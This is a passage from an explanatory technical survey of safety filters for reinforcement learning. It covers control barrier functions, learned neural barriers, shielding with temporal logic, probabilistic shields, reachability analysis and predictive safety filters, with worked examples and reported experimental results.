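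In a second simulation, the policy controlled the fourth car in a line of five. Almost every unfiltered trial had collisions, even late in training, while the filtered trials always kept the required 2-metre gap. DDPG failed to learn a good policy even with the filter, but it stayed safe throughout. This is a large advantage over Lagrangian methods, whose safety depends on how well the learning goes. However, the guarantee requires a valid safe set, which Cheng and colleagues supplied in advance, and it holds only with high probability because the estimate of $d$ could be wrong.

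A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Yang and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated point robot around obstacles, using a filter, an extra reward term, both or neither. The reward term penalized proposals that broke the barrier condition or that the filter had to change. They then measured how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | With filter in use | Without filter in use |
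|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because the filter had kept it from learning the results of its bad proposals. A policy trained this way therefore still needs the filter after training. Combining the filter with the reward term beat the reward term alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, though the gap grew to about 4 points when random disturbances acted on the robot. The filter was more clearly useful during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

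Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and then ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's command would have sent it into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier it caught its feet and stumbled. They didn't report how many attempts they made. Without a filter, the real robot has no formal safety guarantee.

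### Barriers learned as neural networks

Researchers can't write a good barrier by hand for every machine, so many train a neural network to act as one. A typical training procedure samples states and penalizes the network when it gives a positive value to an unsafe state, a negative value to a safe one, or a value that breaks the barrier condition. The resulting neural CBF can handle many more state variables than a method that divides the state space into a grid. But a network with a low average penalty can still give wrong values at states critical to safety.

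In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) trained a standard neural CBF to keep three simulated vehicles apart. In 28% to 31% of the test cases, the network classed the starting state as safe but the vehicles collided. They trained their own network using the equation for the reachability value function, which gives the worst outcome under the best possible actions. That network made the same error in 0.8% to 2.2% of cases.

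They then corrected the network with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin. They simulated 3 million starting states, compared the outcomes with the network's predictions and lowered all its values enough to make false assurances rare. In the test, false assurances fell to zero, but the corrected network wrongly rejected 7% to 16% of cases. The statistical guarantee covers only situations like those in the sample.

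Kim and colleagues also tested three small wheeled robots, which drove towards changing goals for five minutes with each filter. They counted a collision whenever two robots came within 0.4 metres of each other. With a rate constant of 0.5, the standard neural CBF allowed 4.2 collisions a minute, compared with 7.4 with no filter. Their own method allowed 0.4, and its robots reached more goals. This tenfold reduction from the standard neural CBF is impressive, but two collisions in five minutes is still far from the safety guarantee that makes CBFs attractive.

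Recovering that guarantee requires a proof that the network satisfies the barrier condition at every state in its safe set. One approach uses a solver to search for a counterexample, a state with $h \ge 0$ where even the best action lets $h$ fall too fast. If the solver finds one, training continues with that state added. If it proves that none exists, the barrier is valid. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), the time such solvers need can grow exponentially, so they scale poorly to deep networks, and most verification methods also assume full knowledge of the system.

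*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bound propagation to check whole regions of states at once. The technique finds two linear functions that bound a network's output from above and below over a region. If the lower bound meets the condition, every state in the region passes. Otherwise, the program can split the region and try again.

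Checking a large sample of states is easier, but it isn't a proof. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports a drone barrier that met the condition on 99.1% of the states checked in hover and at least 99.9% of the others. Five of 576 flights ended in a collision when the filter used only the barrier and quadratic program, and none did when it also ran a backup check.

### Failures and repairs

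The most basic failure is that the designer's function isn't a valid CBF. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call such a function a candidate and repair it with reachability analysis. Their program starts from the candidate and repeatedly recalculates its value at each point on a grid of states. Each round leaves the function at least as safe as before, and it ends up valid. The process can also enlarge a safe set that was too small. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is typically limited to about six, fewer than the 13 in the drone model that Liu and colleagues used.

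*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grid by simulating a backup policy from the current state at every control step, much like the braking calculation for the car. The simulation has to cover a long enough period. For a Segway, a 5-second horizon overestimated the safe set and led to failures, while 10 seconds was enough.

They extended the method to handle an inaccurate model. Their filter simulates the backup policy under 64 sequences of disturbances and plans for the worst one. They tested it on a small Crazyflie drone, using a crude model that ignored much of the drone's dynamics. The drone avoided the obstacle on all six flight paths with the robust filter, and hit it on all six with the version that assumed the model was accurate. A smaller rate constant also kept the simpler version safe, but nobody could have known the right value beforehand. Sixty-four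 samples can miss the worst disturbance, so the robust filter gives up some of the formal guarantee. Cheng and colleagues make a similar trade-off with their learned model.

Sensing errors matter because the filter calculates $h$ from an estimate of the machine's state. The usual remedy is to add a buffer. *CN-CBF* (2026) describes a delivery robot whose barrier value dipped slightly below zero as it avoided a pedestrian, because of noisy measurements and an imperfect model. A small buffer zone kept the robot from hitting the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues padded their obstacles for the same reason. A buffer works only if the error is smaller than the padding, and it doesn't help with obstacles that the sensors miss completely. Much of the hardware evidence also leaves out sensing errors, since both Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues located their robots with motion-capture cameras.

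Constraints that are each reasonable can still conflict. For example, a robot might be in a narrow corridor with a person walking towards it from each end at 1 m/s. Both people are 1.5 metres away, the robot has to stay 1 metre from each, and $\alpha$ is 1. The first barrier requires the robot to retreat from one person at 0.5 m/s or more, and the second requires the same in the opposite direction, so no action satisfies both. Cheng and colleagues let their program violate the safety condition at a very large penalty, so that the filter still returns the least bad action.

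*CN-CBF* instead combines all the obstacles into one learned barrier, which can account for how they interact. In a test with a small drone and five moving obstacles, this filter avoided a collision, while two filters that used a separate barrier for each obstacle did not. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which also uses a combined barrier of this kind, reports a similar result in one scenario and describes it as "a demonstration rather than a statistical hardware comparison".

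Even a valid barrier with a perfect model can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy always heads straight for it. The filter removes the part of the motion that points at the pillar, which is all of it, so the robot stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) identified a worse problem, in which the filter creates resting points that attract the system from nearby states. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, all 39 of the drone's failures were deadlocks of this general kind, which they left to future work.

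Deadlock can also lead to collisions. Kim and colleagues saw deadlock with every CBF method they tested on their wheeled robots, and the deadlocked robots eventually drifted into states that the networks had not been trained on and collided. They added a rule that if two robots kept nearly the same heading for a full second, the controller would stop steering them towards their goals and turn them away from each other. A learning policy may be able to avoid deadlock by itself, because it earns no reward for progress while it is stuck, so training favours finding a way around the obstacle.

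## Shielding

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Shields suit problems with a limited number of distinct situations, while control barrier functions suit machines that follow known equations of motion. Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds". They come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves systems correct. Roderick Bloem and others proposed them in 2015 to enforce rules on a running system, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

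### From a written rule to a shield

In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. People draw between 0 and 1 litre a second from the tank, and the valve lets in between 1 and 2 when open. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, and the agent has to learn to keep energy use low. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

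The first step is to write these rules in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events:

$$G(\text{level} > 0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\;\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed}\big)$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The last part requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. A fourth part, left out here, sets the same requirement for opening the valve. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state when they break the rule. This method works only for rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank must be refilled eventually" does not qualify, because the tank could always be refilled later.

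The second step is to build an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it only has to describe how fast the level can rise and fall. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include behaviour the real tank never shows.

The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players. The environment picks any change in the water level that the abstraction allows, and the system picks a valve setting. The system wins if the game never reaches the error state. A strategy that wins against every allowed change also works for real water, whose changes aren't chosen to defeat it. The tank game has 602 states.

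The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The program finds it by deletion. It starts with $F$, the states where nothing has gone wrong yet, and repeats

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } W_k \,\}$$

until a round deletes nothing. What remains is the winning region $W$, and the shield permits an action if all its possible results lie in $W$.

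The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second would bring the level to 100 with no outflow. This limit follows from the rules and the abstraction, so nobody had to work it out by hand.

### A robot, a cart and a corridor

The deletion is easier to follow in a smaller game. A corridor has six cells, numbered 1 to 6, and next to cell 1 is an alcove that only the robot can enter. A cart also moves along the corridor, and the robot is always between the cart and the alcove. On each turn, the robot moves one cell towards the alcove ("in"), moves one cell away from it ("out"), or stays. Then the cart moves up to two cells in either direction. The rule is that they must never collide.

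The two are apart in 21 states: six with the robot in the alcove, five with it in cell 1, four in cell 2, three in cell 3, two in cell 4 and one in cell 5.

1. The first round deletes the states where a collision may be unavoidable on this turn. If the robot is in cell 2 and the cart in cell 3, the robot can retreat to cell 1, but the cart can follow it there. The same applies to cells 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. With the robot in cell 1 and the cart in cell 2, the alcove saves the robot. This leaves 17 states.
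2. The second round deletes two more. If the robot is in cell 3 and the cart in cell 5, the robot can retreat to cell 2, but the cart can then move to cell 3, which gives a state already deleted. The same happens with the robot in cell 4 and the cart in cell 6.
3. The third round deletes nothing, so the remaining 15 states are the winning region.

The shield is now just a table:

| Robot | Cart | Permitted moves |
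|---|---|---|
| Alcove | Cells 1–3 | Stay |
| Alcove | Cells 4–6 | Stay, out |
| Cell 1 | Cells 2–3 | In |
| Cell 1 | Cells 4–5 | In, stay |
| Cell 1 | Cell 6 | In, stay, out |
| Cell 2 | Cells 4–5 | In |
| Cell 2 | Cell 6 | In, stay |
| Cell 3 | Cell 6 | In |

The shield lets the robot enter cell 2 only when the cart is at the far end of the corridor. That is very cautious if the cart usually ignores the robot, but the shield has to account for a cart that chases the robot.

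### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-shield works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

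They tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Shielded agents never broke the rules, and in most tests they also learned faster. The car's shield had information only about which walls were within 60 pixels, yet the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. These problems were small, and every shield with a reported computing time took at most two seconds to compute.

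*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveyed 47 works on methods with hard guarantees and sorted them by how they deal with unsafe actions. Masking removes those actions from the agent's options, as a pre-shield does. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen at random or by a fallback controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, as the quadratic program used with a control barrier function does.

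The choice affects learning by changing how often the agent tries each safe action. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 and the cart in cell 4, so "out" is forbidden. The policy gives "in" a probability of 0.5, "stay" 0.3 and "out" 0.2. Masking rescales the two permitted moves to 0.625 and 0.375. Random replacement splits the forbidden 0.2 equally, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Projection turns every "out" into "stay", the nearest permitted move, which gives 0.5 and 0.5. With continuous actions, projection makes the agent spend a disproportionate amount of time on the boundary of what is safe.

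Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and on stabilizing a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with ten training runs per setup. On the pendulum, most setups earned nearly the same reward. The table gives the average reward of the trained drone policies for three of the five algorithms, with random replacement and no extra penalties. Values closer to zero are better.

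| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.90 |

No protected policy violated the safety rule. Without protection, the trained continuous PPO and TD3 policies had violation rates of 0.94 and 0.95, but the discrete PPO policy never violated the rule.

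Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is simple to build. But each method does best in one row of the table, and the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. With discrete PPO, replacement beat masking by 0.12, and its standard deviation was 0.16. The kind of replacement mattered about as much as the choice of method. Compared with random safe actions, a fallback controller did far worse with discrete PPO (−0.34) but better with continuous PPO (−0.27). Results from two small tasks don't show which method is best in general.

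The practical objections to projection are more convincing than the scores. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution, so projection still needed a fallback. Projection also leaves the system at the edge of its safe set, where few actions are safe on the next step. Masking is easy with a short list of actions, but the version tested for continuous actions works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range of actions.

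### What the guarantee covers

A classical shield, one that allows no risk at all, gives a very strong guarantee. The system never breaks the rule at any step, during training or afterwards, whatever policy the agent follows. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues is short. The system starts in the winning region, the shield permits only actions that keep it there, and every state in the region has at least one such action. The guarantee rests on these conditions:

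- The abstraction covers everything the real environment can do.
- The shield receives correct information about the current state.
- The system starts in the winning region.
- Every action passes through the shield before it takes effect.

The guarantee covers only the written rule. If the rule leaves out a danger, so does the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. The shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. A coarse abstraction fits many environments besides the real one, so the shield may block many actions that are actually harmless.

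### When the abstraction is wrong

In the game, the system wins automatically as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. This rule makes sense mathematically, because no strategy can prepare for everything, but it means that the shield is not designed to handle such cases. If the cart in the corridor can actually move three cells in a turn, the shield permits a robot in cell 1 to stay there when the cart is in cell 4, and the cart can hit it on the same turn.

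An abstraction can also become wrong over time. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a load makes it 25% heavier, it needs just over 31 metres with the same brakes, so a shield that starts braking 27 metres from a wall will let it crash. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports this kind of failure. When the system changed and the shield did not, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and a high mass. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions over the whole range tested, but in practice someone has to notice the change before an accident.

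A monitor can help by checking observed behaviour against the model. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that starts with several candidate models and stays safe as long as at least one is correct at all times. This is a weaker assumption than that a single given model is correct, but someone must still have included a correct model among the candidates.

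### Allowing some risk

Planning for the worst case can make a shield useless. If the cart had even a tiny chance of racing down the whole corridor in one turn, the shield would never let the robot leave the alcove. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the adversarial game with a Markov decision process, a model that includes the probability of each outcome.

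Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write the usual test as

$$\delta \cdot Q(s,a) \le V(s).$$

$V(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability if the agent takes action $a$ first. The designer picks $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a 1% risk and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2%. TempestPy, the tool presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computes the risk of each action from a safety rule, a model and a threshold that the user supplies.

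The threshold applies to each decision separately. If a shield tolerates an extra 1% risk of a crash per decision, an agent that uses this allowance 100 times will crash with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Heck and colleagues point out that these shields don't guarantee any limit on the total risk.

They also prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without interfering with at least one safe policy. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the total crash probability may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts crashes half the time and meets the limit, but a policy that takes both always crashes. When the robot arrives on one side, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. It therefore has to block at least one shortcut to stop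 the policy that takes both, which also interferes with the safe policy that takes only that shortcut.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as badly as possible everywhere else and permits risky actions only after enough safe ones. It keeps the total risk under the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else and permits only the safest actions once the agent has used up its risk allowance. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. The most promising version starts out strict and permits more as it processes records of what the agent does. It keeps the full guarantee throughout and was much more permissive than the other safe shields, though it can need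 many records.

### Hidden states and learned models

The corridor shield assumes that the robot knows where the cart is. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 and a poor sensor shows only that the cart is in cell 3 or 4. Staying is safe if the cart is in cell 4 but not if it is in cell 3, so the shield can permit only the retreat into the alcove.

When the system's state is only partly observable, the shield generally has to track every state the system might be in. This makes the calculation much bigger, because 15 states can form 32,767 different non-empty sets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies shields for this setting. An earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, notes that the underlying problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. It computes shields with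 satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, and these solvers scale well in practice.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) covers the case where nobody has a model and the agent builds one from experience. The shield then has to make an assumption about events the agent has never seen. It may permit a fatal action if it treats them as impossible, or permit nothing if it treats them all as possible. Suppose the robot has watched the cart for 1,000 turns and never seen it move three cells. With 95% confidence, the chance of such a move is below about 0.3% per turn, but at a rate of 0.3% it would probably happen within the next 1,000 turns. A shield learned from data can reduce accidents, but it can't offer the hard guarantee of a classical shield without further assumptions.

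Shielding is easier when only a few numbers are unknown. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield starts from a proof that contains unknown parameters and narrows their possible range while the system runs. This seems more realistic for machines, since engineers often know the equations but not the exact mass or friction.

### State explosion

Each object added to the model multiplies the number of states. In the corridor, the robot has seven possible positions and a cart has six, which makes 42 combinations, including impossible ones. With ten carts there would be about 423 million. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the original method works only for small, discrete state spaces. Long rules make the problem worse because they need larger automata.

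Alshiekh and colleagues answer that the shield needs to model only what matters for safety. Their tank shield ignores energy use, and their car shield ignores the car's exact position. This works well when most of the environment is irrelevant to the safety rule, but it doesn't help a robot in a crowd, where the shield has to model every person.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) postpones the analysis of actions until the agent is running, so the program can concentrate on situations that may come up soon. The analysis then has to finish before the agent needs to act. For machines with continuous states, engineers more often use a safety filter that works directly on the equations of motion, without a finite model.

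### Policies that rely on the shield

A policy can come to depend on a post-shield, as it can on a filter built from a control barrier function, because the agent may earn a good reward after proposing an unsafe action that the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the shield stays active after training. They also considered punishing the agent for each corrected proposal, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so they say the shield is still needed.

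In the drone experiments, the training method greatly affected how often the shield had to correct the finished policy. When continuous PPO learned as if it had chosen the replacement actions itself, the shield replaced 86% of the policy's actions. With a penalty for each correction, the shield replaced only 10%, and the policy also earned more reward. With discrete PPO, the penalty reduced the share of replaced actions from 82% to almost zero. A policy that rarely needs correction is still not safe to use without a shield, because one unsafe action may be enough to cause an accident.

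Relying on the shield can also lower performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most post-shields intervene only when the agent is about to act unsafely, and that the forced correction may be a poor move for the task. As with deadlock, training with the shield in place can teach the agent to avoid such situations. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that the safety requirement causes no additional loss of long-run performance if a sufficiently permissive filter is used in both training and deployment.

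## Safety filters from reachability analysis and predictive control

The usefulness of a control barrier function or a shield depends on its safe set, and large safe sets are hard to find. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set by treating safety as a game against the worst disturbance. For machines with many state variables, this usually requires a neural network, whose errors undermine the safety guarantee. Predictive safety filters avoid computing the largest set by planning, at every step, a short route from the current state to a small set of states that the designer already knows to be safe.

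### A game against the worst disturbance

In a shield's game, the system either breaks the rule or doesn't. Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit problems at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, called this a game of kind. He showed that one can replace it with a game of degree, in which the players compete over a quantity. For example, an evader can try to maximize its closest distance to a pursuer, who tries to minimize it. Hsu and colleagues explain that the best strategies in the game of degree are also the best ways to escape or to capture.

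Reachability analysis uses the same trick. The designer writes a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative in exactly those states that count as failures. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. The value function $V(x)$ is the lowest margin the machine will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\;\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\; V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

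Here $f$ gives the next state after action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The disturbance covers whatever the model can't predict, such as wind, worn motors and errors in the model, within bounds that the designer sets. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set.

Suppose a warehouse robot must not cross a line on the floor, and its margin is its distance from the line. Each second it moves forward by its current speed and can then change that speed by up to 1 m/s, but it can't reverse. If it starts 5 metres from the line at 3 m/s and brakes as hard as it can, its distances over the next three seconds are 2, 0 and −1 metres. The value of its starting state is therefore −1. If it started 6 metres away at the same speed, it would stop exactly on the line, so the value would be 0.

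Now suppose the floor is slippery, and the robot may slide up to half a metre further each second it moves. If it starts at 3 m/s, 6 metres from the line, it could end up 1.5 metres over, so it now needs 7.5 metres.

A program finds these values by setting $V = g$ everywhere and applying the equation until nothing changes. For the robot at 5 metres on a dry floor, the estimate goes from 5 to 2, 0 and −1 and stays there. The same calculation supplies a backup action for every state:

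$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\max_u\,\min_d\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

The simplest filter allows a proposed action if the worst possible next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise takes the backup action. Suppose the robot is 8.5 metres from the line and moving at 3 m/s on the slippery floor. If it holds its speed, in the worst case it will be 5 metres away a second later, still at 3 m/s and unable to stop in time. The filter therefore brakes. In the worst case the robot is then 5 metres away at 2 m/s, and it needs only 4 metres to stop.

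No correct filter can interfere less than this one, but it can make control jittery. When a policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the filter repeatedly overrides it completely and then returns control. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) attribute the jitter to the sudden switching and the backup actions, which tend to be extreme. They worked out the full set of safe actions at each state, so that a filter can move the policy's proposed action into that set instead of switching to the backup.

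### From grids to neural networks

The standard method stores the value function at points on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the warehouse robot's two state variables need 10,000 cells, and six variables need 10¹². At four bytes per cell, one copy of the six-variable grid takes 4 terabytes, and the program must update every cell repeatedly. A coarser grid with 30 points per dimension has 729 million cells in six dimensions, which is manageable, but a seventh variable raises that to about 22 billion. The 13-variable drone model of Liu and colleagues would need 10²⁶ cells at 100 points per dimension.

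RL estimates value functions from experience without a grid, so it is an obvious alternative. But ordinary RL adds up rewards over time, while safety depends on the smallest margin at any step. A robot that keeps a wide margin for 99 steps and crashes on the hundredth still has a high total.

Using the reachability equation directly as a learning rule doesn't work either, because the equation may not correct a wrong estimate. Suppose no state has a margin below −100 and the first guess is $V = -100$ everywhere. The minimum in the equation is then always −100, so the guess satisfies the equation and never improves.

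Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount. Without a disturbance, the update is

$$V(x) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

If the margin is 5 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update changes −100 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5, and the second gives −80.05. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. An update that always shrinks errors by at least a fixed fraction is a contraction mapping, which has exactly one solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

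The discount also distorts the answer. The robot at 5 metres and 3 m/s on a dry floor is certain to cross the line, and its true value is −1. Applying the discounted equation to its three remaining steps gives:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Computed value | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.90 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | Safe |

The last answer is dangerously wrong. The distortion disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning slows because each update removes less of the error. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes earlier discounted methods for changing what the value means, and proposes an update that keeps the boundary of the reachable set correct.

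To learn the value function, an agent tries an action, observes the margin and the next state, and moves its estimate towards the right-hand side of the update. It needs no equations of motion, and it can learn from near misses because the margin shrinks before a failure. A network trained only on a record of failures gets much less information, and Hsu and colleagues consider that approach impractical on real robots without a good simulator.

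Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Later work handles disturbances by training a second policy as the opponent. Hsu and colleagues show a four-legged robot using such a filter to stay upright when kicked.

When the equations are known, a network can also learn directly from them. Borquez and colleagues did this for a rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing pad. Training took about two hours on one graphics card, and they then computed a high-confidence bound on the network's error.

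### Planning a way back to safety

A predictive safety filter works only from the machine's current state, so it doesn't need the value of every state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, adapted the idea from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. The two, from a control institute at ETH Zurich, presented the filter as a response to the safe exploration problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

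At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S.$$

The plan starts from the machine's current state $x_0$. Every state along it must satisfy the safety constraints $X$, and every action must respect the machine's limits $U$. The plan must end in the terminal safe set $S$, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For many robots, $S$ can be the states in which the robot is standing still in a clear spot. Among all such plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal, and carries out only that action.

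Suppose the warehouse robot is 20 metres from the line on a dry floor, moving at 3 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating to 4 m/s. With a five-step horizon, the filter can plan to accelerate once and then brake four times. The robot would stop 7 metres from the line, so the filter allows the acceleration. With a four-step horizon, the robot could not stop within the horizon after accelerating, so the filter makes it hold its speed. With a three-step horizon, the robot has to brake immediately, although the line is still far away. A short horizon saves computation but can make the robot needlessly slow.

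The filter keeps its last valid plan. If it can't find a new one at the next step, it follows the rest of the old plan into the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. With a perfect model, this gives a simple proof that a machine that starts with a valid plan stays safe.

Models are imperfect, so Wabersich and Zeilinger also developed a probabilistic version. It uses a model learned from data and surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the real path with a chosen probability. The filter tightens the constraints to leave room for the tube. It also limits how uncertain the model may be along the plan, so the machine enters unfamiliar regions cautiously. They illustrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, with initial data only from around the downward position.

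The guarantee still depends on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints. It always has a solution, which steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

Model predictive shielding is a simpler related method that uses a fallback policy supplied by the designer, such as full braking, instead of searching for a plan. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allows the action if the simulation ends safely in the terminal set.

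### One structure behind the filters

Hsu and colleagues show that these methods and control barrier functions have the same three parts:

- The fallback policy is a way to keep the machine safe from its current state.
- The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after a proposed action.
- The intervention rule decides what to do when the monitor rejects a proposal.

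Their theorem has two main conditions. The monitor must approve an action only if the fallback could keep the machine safe afterwards, and whenever the fallback's own action passes the monitor's check, the action the filter finally chooses must pass too. If the fallback passes at the start, the machine then stays safe forever, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof shows step by step that each approved action leads to a state where the fallback still works, even if the machine never uses it.

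A reachability filter uses the value of the worst next state as its monitor and the backup action as its fallback. With a control barrier function, the fallback is the action that raises the barrier fastest, which the filter never has to compute explicitly. The theorem also requires the barrier's rate constant times the length of a control step to be below 1. This explains why the earlier robot hit a wall, since its rate constant of 2 and one update per second give a product of 2.

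The theorem extends to robots that don't know their surroundings. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building. Its monitor approves an action only if the robot could afterwards stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. The robot never hits a wall, even one it hasn't seen, provided nothing else moves and the sensors never mistake occupied space for free space.

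The methods differ mostly in what they need to know and when they do the hard computation:

| Method | What it needs | Work before use | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid barrier | Finding the barrier | A small quadratic program |
| Reachability on a grid | Equations of motion and bounds on the disturbance | Computing every cell | Looking up the next state's value |
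| Learned reachability | A margin function and a simulator or machine to practise on | Training, often for millions of steps | Running a neural network |
| Predictive safety filter | A model and a terminal safe set with its controller | Finding the terminal set | Solving a planning problem |
| Model predictive shielding | A model, a fallback policy and a terminal safe set | Designing or training the fallback | Simulating the fallback |

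Grid-based reachability is the best choice for a machine with very few state variables, because it finds the largest safe set and leaves little to compute while the machine is running. For machines with more state variables and a good model, a predictive filter seems more practical, as long as the computer can solve the planning problem in time.

The categories also overlap. A smooth reachability value function is a valid control barrier function, so a filter can combine the largest safe set with gentle corrections. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) puts model predictive shielding and two related methods into one framework and compares them by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive.

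### Whether filtering harms learning

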